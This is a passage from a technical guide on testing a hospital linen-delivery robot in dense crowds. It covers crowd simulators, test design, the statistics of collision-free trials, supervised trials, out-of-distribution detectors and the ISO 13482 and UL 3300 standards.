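Closed-loop simulation lets the team test the robot in a simulated crowd of 2 people per square metre without putting anyone at risk. The result depends on what those people do when the robot gets in their way, and four simulators handle this very differently.

*SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) replays the movements of real pedestrians from older street recordings, in 33 scenes of up to a minute each with an average of 44 people. If the robot hits a pedestrian, the simulator records a collision and the pedestrian continues along the recorded path. The team assumes that people preferred the paths they took when no robot was present, so a robot that gets in their way has probably disturbed them.

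SEAN 2.0 usually moves its pedestrians by the social force model, so they steer around the robot. *HuNavSim* (2023) adds individual reactions to that model. According to Francis and colleagues, its simulated people can be indifferent, surprised, curious, fearful or aggressive. That range suits the last two rows of the table better than uniform behaviour does.

*NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians with learned models. A diffusion model generates each person's path for the next five seconds from their past movement, their neighbours' past movement and a map. A second network then moves the joints of a simulated body so that it follows the path. Simulating the body may be useful for a camera-based model, because people turn their hips and shoulders as well as change position.

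| Simulator | What moves the people | Do they react to the robot? | How realism was checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocNavBench | Recorded walking paths | No | The paths are real, but nobody was reacting to a robot |
| SEAN 2.0 | Social force model, or replayed paths | Yes, except in replay | No check of reactions in either comparison table |
| HuNavSim | Social force model and individual reactions | Yes, in several ways | No check of reactions in either comparison table |
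| NavIsaacLab | Learned paths and body movements | Designed to | Comparison with recorded body motion, plus counts of falls and collisions |

The comparison tables by Francis and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues list the rules that control how simulated people move, but not whether those people react to a robot as real people do.

Xia and colleagues report the most detailed checks, which mostly concern how bodies move. Their controller followed 64.6% of recorded movements without the average position error exceeding half a metre. In eight scenes with 3 to 15 pedestrians each, the learned path generator succeeded 88.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the social force model using the same bodies. Collisions between agents fell from 17.2% to 7.8%. These results suggest that the simulated crowd moves more smoothly, but they don't show that its members respond realistically to a robot.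 Some collisions in the hospital test could therefore be caused by flaws in the simulated crowd.

None of the four is clearly best for the hospital. Replayed people represent those who ignore the robot, and reactive people represent those who make way. If the robot does well with both, the result depends less on one assumption about behaviour. But replayed people never make room, so at 2 people per square metre the team will have to rely more on reactive crowds. The team may also have to build its own simulated wheelchair users, since Xia and colleagues list even varied clothing and body types as future work.

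### One change at a time, then combinations

The team starts with a crowd like the one in the training data and changes one factor at a time, so that it can tell which change causes trouble. For example, it might raise density in steps from 0.5 to 2, then return to 0.5 and make people walk faster. Yao and colleagues used this method in their tests with rushing people and groups, and Zhang and colleagues used it to test density.

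Two baselines make the results easier to interpret. Francis and colleagues suggest comparing the model with a very simple controller, such as one that drives straight to the goal and stops at obstacles, and, if possible, with a person driving the robot. If the person also fails at 2 people per square metre, the task is probably too hard. If the simple controller does as well as the learned model, training has added little in that crowd.

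Changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In a corridor 2.5 metres wide, a robot 0.6 metres wide and a wheelchair 0.7 metres wide leave 1.2 metres free. If the robot instead meets two colleagues walking side by side, who need about 1.2 metres, about 0.7 metres is left. If the wheelchair user and the colleagues pass each other beside the robot, there is no free space.

With the six factors in the table and four levels of each, changing one factor at a time takes 19 conditions, including the original. Testing every pair of changes adds 135. Testing every combination takes 4⁶, or 4,096, conditions, which at 300 runs each is over 1.2 million runs. It is therefore sensible to stop exhaustive testing at pairs, then test a few larger combinations that staff know to be common, such as a fast-moving bed team in a dense crowd.

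If the team retrains the model after a failure, it should repeat the earlier tests, because a change that helps the robot push through a crowd might make it pass too close to a lone patient at night.

### Searching for failures automatically

A grid of conditions can miss a failure that needs exact timing, such as the robot hitting a porter who comes out of a side door just as it moves round a group. The team can use a program to search for such cases. The program might run 1,000 random scenes, keep the 50 in which the robot came closest to hitting someone, and create new scenes by slightly changing people's speeds, positions and starting times. It then repeats the process with the new scenes, since a scene similar to a near miss may produce a collision.

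If one random scene in 10,000 leads to a collision, 10,000 random runs have only a 63% chance of finding one. A guided search, which uses near misses to choose the next scenes to test, may find one much sooner if similar scenes are also risky. But near misses don't help locate a failure that comes without warning, such as a software fault triggered by exactly 17 people, so the search may do no better than random testing.

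If the search finds 40 collisions in 5,000 runs, the failure rate isn't 0.8%, because the program deliberately picked dangerous scenes. Some of the 40 may also be impossible, for example if a person reverses direction instantly. A search that finds no collisions doesn't prove safety either, since the program can vary only what the simulator includes. If the simulator has no drip stands, the search will never find a problem with one.

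### Staged encounters with briefed participants

The team first tests the robot with real people in a closed-off corridor or a training room. A copy of the 15-square-metre area outside the lifts needs 15 participants to reach 1 person per square metre, and 30 to reach 2. The team starts with a few people and a low speed, keeps a supervisor at the stop button, and adds people only after the previous step has gone well.

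Francis and colleagues recommend writing a "scenario card" for each type of encounter. The card describes the space, the robot's task, what people intend to do, what counts as success and how the encounter might fail. Their list includes several scenes that suit the hospital, such as a blind corner, a narrow doorway, a flow of people crossing the robot's path, and a robot surrounded by people who are standing still. They also advise against scripting people too tightly, because the test should also record unusual reactions. For example, testers might ask a participant to reach a lift within 20 seconds while reading a message, without giving any instructions about the robot.

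Test results can depend on who takes part. Some researchers who worked on the guidelines described robots that had a good record around their developers but then hit visitors. A later review found that the developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way. The hospital therefore needs participants who haven't encountered the robot before, and it can invite each person only a few times before they also learn how it behaves.

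Experience with robots also affects ratings. The same researchers report that people unfamiliar with robots were less forgiving of errors than robot researchers, who were less forgiving than staff who managed robots every day. A short questionnaire could ask "How safe was the robot's motion?" with answers from "unsafe" to "safe" and a "not applicable" option. Long or frequent surveys tend to produce fewer and less reliable answers.

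Staged tests still leave out a good deal. Participants know that a robot is coming and that someone will stop it. A healthy volunteer in a borrowed wheelchair can't show how a regular wheelchair user would respond, so the hospital should invite regular users, with their consent and extra protection. Biswas and colleagues also warn that people who have to follow set paths may behave unnaturally.

### What three, 30 or 300 clean trials prove

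Suppose the robot completes n independent trips without a collision, and its true chance of a collision on each trip is p. The probability of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this good would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trips without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
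| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n, the bound is close to 3 divided by n. Three collision-free runs, the number of runs in several of the real-robot tests described earlier, can't rule out a collision rate above 50%. Francis and colleagues suggest at least 30 real-robot trials as a rule of thumb, or a number calculated from the variation in the data. Thirty trials may be enough to reveal a large difference between two controllers, but is far too few to show that collisions are rare.

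Even 300 trips without a collision may not satisfy the hospital, because the upper bound on the collision rate is still about 1%. At 100 trips a day, a 1% rate would mean an average of one collision a day. If the team observes one collision in 300 trips, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

The team also can't keep restarting the count after collisions until it gets 300 clean trips in a row. A robot that collides on 1% of its trips has about a 5% chance of passing any one attempt, so it will eventually pass if the team keeps trying. Starting again makes sense after a real change to the robot, but the team should still report the earlier attempts.

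These bounds assume that the trips are independent and come from the conditions in which the robot will work. Repeating one scene breaks both assumptions. Suppose the team stages 30 different encounters and repeats each of them 10 times. If repeats always produce the same result, the 300 trials contain only as much information as 30, and the bound is 9.5%. If results within an encounter have a correlation r, a rough effective number of trials is

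n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of repeats. With r = 0.5 and m = 10, the 300 trials count as about 55, which gives a bound of about 5%.

Repeating the same encounters doesn't show how the robot will handle ones missing from the test. If it passes a nurse walking straight ahead 3,000 times without failing, the team knows a lot about how it handles that encounter but almost nothing about how it will respond to a child running out of a side room. When money is limited, testing 300 varied encounters once each is usually more useful than testing 10 encounters 30 times each. Simulator results have a further limitation, because 3,000 runs without a failure put an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator, and the real rate could still be much higher.

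### Supervised trips and rules for stopping

In the last stage, the robot works in the real corridor with a trained person beside it. It begins at quiet times and moves to busier ones only if it meets the criteria for the previous level. The team writes the stopping rules before the first trip, when nobody has a deadline to meet. For example:

- Any contact with a person ends the trial until the team has found the cause.
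- Two near misses in one day return the robot to the previous density level.
- More than one intervention in 50 trips stops any move to busier times.
- Any blocked bed or emergency team removes the robot from the corridor immediately.

These trials can reveal situations nobody thought to simulate, such as a reflective floor after cleaning or visitors who follow the robot because they think it knows the way. But the evidence accumulates slowly. If the robot makes six trips a day at shift change, 300 trips take 50 days, and many involve the same staff.

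The supervisor also changes what the trial measures. People may keep clear of the supervisor instead of the robot, and if the supervisor intervenes early, the team can't see what the robot would have done. The team can partly address this by moving the supervisor further away as the trial progresses and by replaying each intervention in simulation. The team should also keep recording after the trial, because people behave differently on their hundredth meeting with a robot than on their tenth, as Francis and colleagues note. Staff may get better at avoiding the robot or stop paying attention to it, while new visitors will still arrive each day.

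### Detecting unfamiliar scenes during operation

No test covers every situation, so the robot may need a way to recognise scenes unlike its training data. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is. One common method measures how far the model's internal representation of an image is from its representations of the training images. If the score passes a threshold, the robot slows down, waits or calls for help.

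Choosing the detector's threshold means balancing missed scenes against false alarms. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 scenes are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of familiar scenes. It then gives 36 correct alarms and 48 false ones, and misses 4 unfamiliar scenes. If only one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, it gives about 55 false alarms for each correct one, and staff may start to ignore its alarms.

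If a detector checks four images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate per image produces a false alarm about every five seconds. At a rate of one in 10,000 images, there would be one every 42 minutes on average. The detector could wait for several unusual images in a row before raising an alarm, but a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels another metre during a two-second delay.

An unfamiliar image isn't necessarily dangerous either. A detector may raise an alarm at new posters that the robot can drive past safely, but miss the danger in an ordinary-looking corridor where people won't make way. If it checks only single images, it can't detect changes in people's behaviour. Tracking forecast errors, as Yao and colleagues' prediction regions do, would help detect these changes, but only after a delay.

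The detector can also fail to generalise. The team can measure its false alarms on familiar recordings, but can measure its missed alarms only on the unfamiliar examples the team has collected, so a detector that flags crowds and wheelchairs in testing may still miss smoke.

The robot's response to an alarm needs testing too. Stopping among 30 people may create a new hazard, so the alarm is most useful before the robot enters the crowd. In this corridor, a ceiling camera that counts people near the lifts might detect crowding more reliably than a general detector. The robot could then wait in an alcove until the crowd clears.

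### What ISO 13482 and UL 3300 cover

Two safety standards are relevant to robots like this one, though their published descriptions don't set out a crowd test. ISO, the international standards body, published the current edition of ISO 13482 in 2014, and a second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, is due to replace it. ISO registered the final draft for approval on 24 July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026.

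The new edition covers service robots in personal and commercial use. It includes conditions for physical contact between people and robots, and information on functional safety, which is whether protective systems such as an emergency stop work when needed. It excludes industrial and medical applications, so a hospital should establish whether its robot is covered before relying on the standard. A linen robot may well count as a commercial service robot, but a robot with a part in treatment might not. The earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), also contained no requirements for service robots in road traffic, which matters more for pavement deliveries than for corridors.

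UL 3300, whose current edition is from 2024, is a US and Canadian standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. According to UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2024), it covers commercial robots that run indoors or outdoors without help from an instructed or skilled person. The linen robot would fit that description once its supervised trial ends.

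UL 3300 requires robots to cause no danger in normal use or foreseeable misuse, according to *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* from UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE). Deliberately blocking a robot could reasonably count as foreseeable misuse. The standard also covers mobility and different classes of user, and ULSE's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) presents it as relevant to disabled people near robots.

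A certificate can therefore support part of the hospital's case, such as the robot's braking or electrical safety. The hospital would still need its own evidence of how this model performs in this corridor at 2 people per square metre.

### What a bounded operating range can claim

No test sequence, however long, can cover every way in which a crowd might change. Children may invent a new game, a ceiling may leak, or a concert may bring 200 visitors to the ward.

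The team can respond by narrowing its claim. Suppose the tests went well up to 1 person per square metre, but the robot began to freeze above that. The team could claim that in this corridor, at no more than 1 person per square metre and with the mix of people and speeds it tested, the collision rate is below 1% per trip with 95% confidence. Outside those limits, the robot would wait in its alcove.

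The value of this claim depends on how much of the robot's work falls inside the tested range. Let s be that share, and u the upper bound on the failure rate inside it. If nothing is known about the rest, the overall failure rate could be as high as

su + (1 − s).

With s = 0.9 and u = 0.01, the limit is 10.9%. If the robot recognises 95% of the situations outside its range and waits safely in them, the second term shrinks from 10% to 0.5%, and the limit falls to 1.4%. Recognising situations outside the range can therefore improve safety more than further testing inside it. But the 95% figure also needs evidence, and there may be none for situations that nobody has thought of.

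The robot also needs a safety margin below its tested limit of 1 person per square metre. If density rises by 0.5 people per square metre each minute before shift change, it can rise by about 0.33 during the 40 seconds the robot takes to cross the corridor. To stay below 1, the robot must enter at a true density of no more than 0.67. If its camera misses up to 30% of people because others hide them, it should wait whenever it counts more than about 0.47 people per square metre. The highest true density at which it enters is then about 0.47 if the camera misses no one and about 0.67 if it misses 30%.

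Some limits are difficult for a robot to check. It can count people, but it may not recognise that someone is confused, has poor hearing or is about to faint. The hospital has to cover these cases with other measures, such as a low speed, a soft bumper or a rule that keeps the robot off certain wards. The claim is also no longer valid when conditions change. If the hospital moves its shift change, opens a new entrance or installs an updated model, the team has to repeat the audit and any affected tests.
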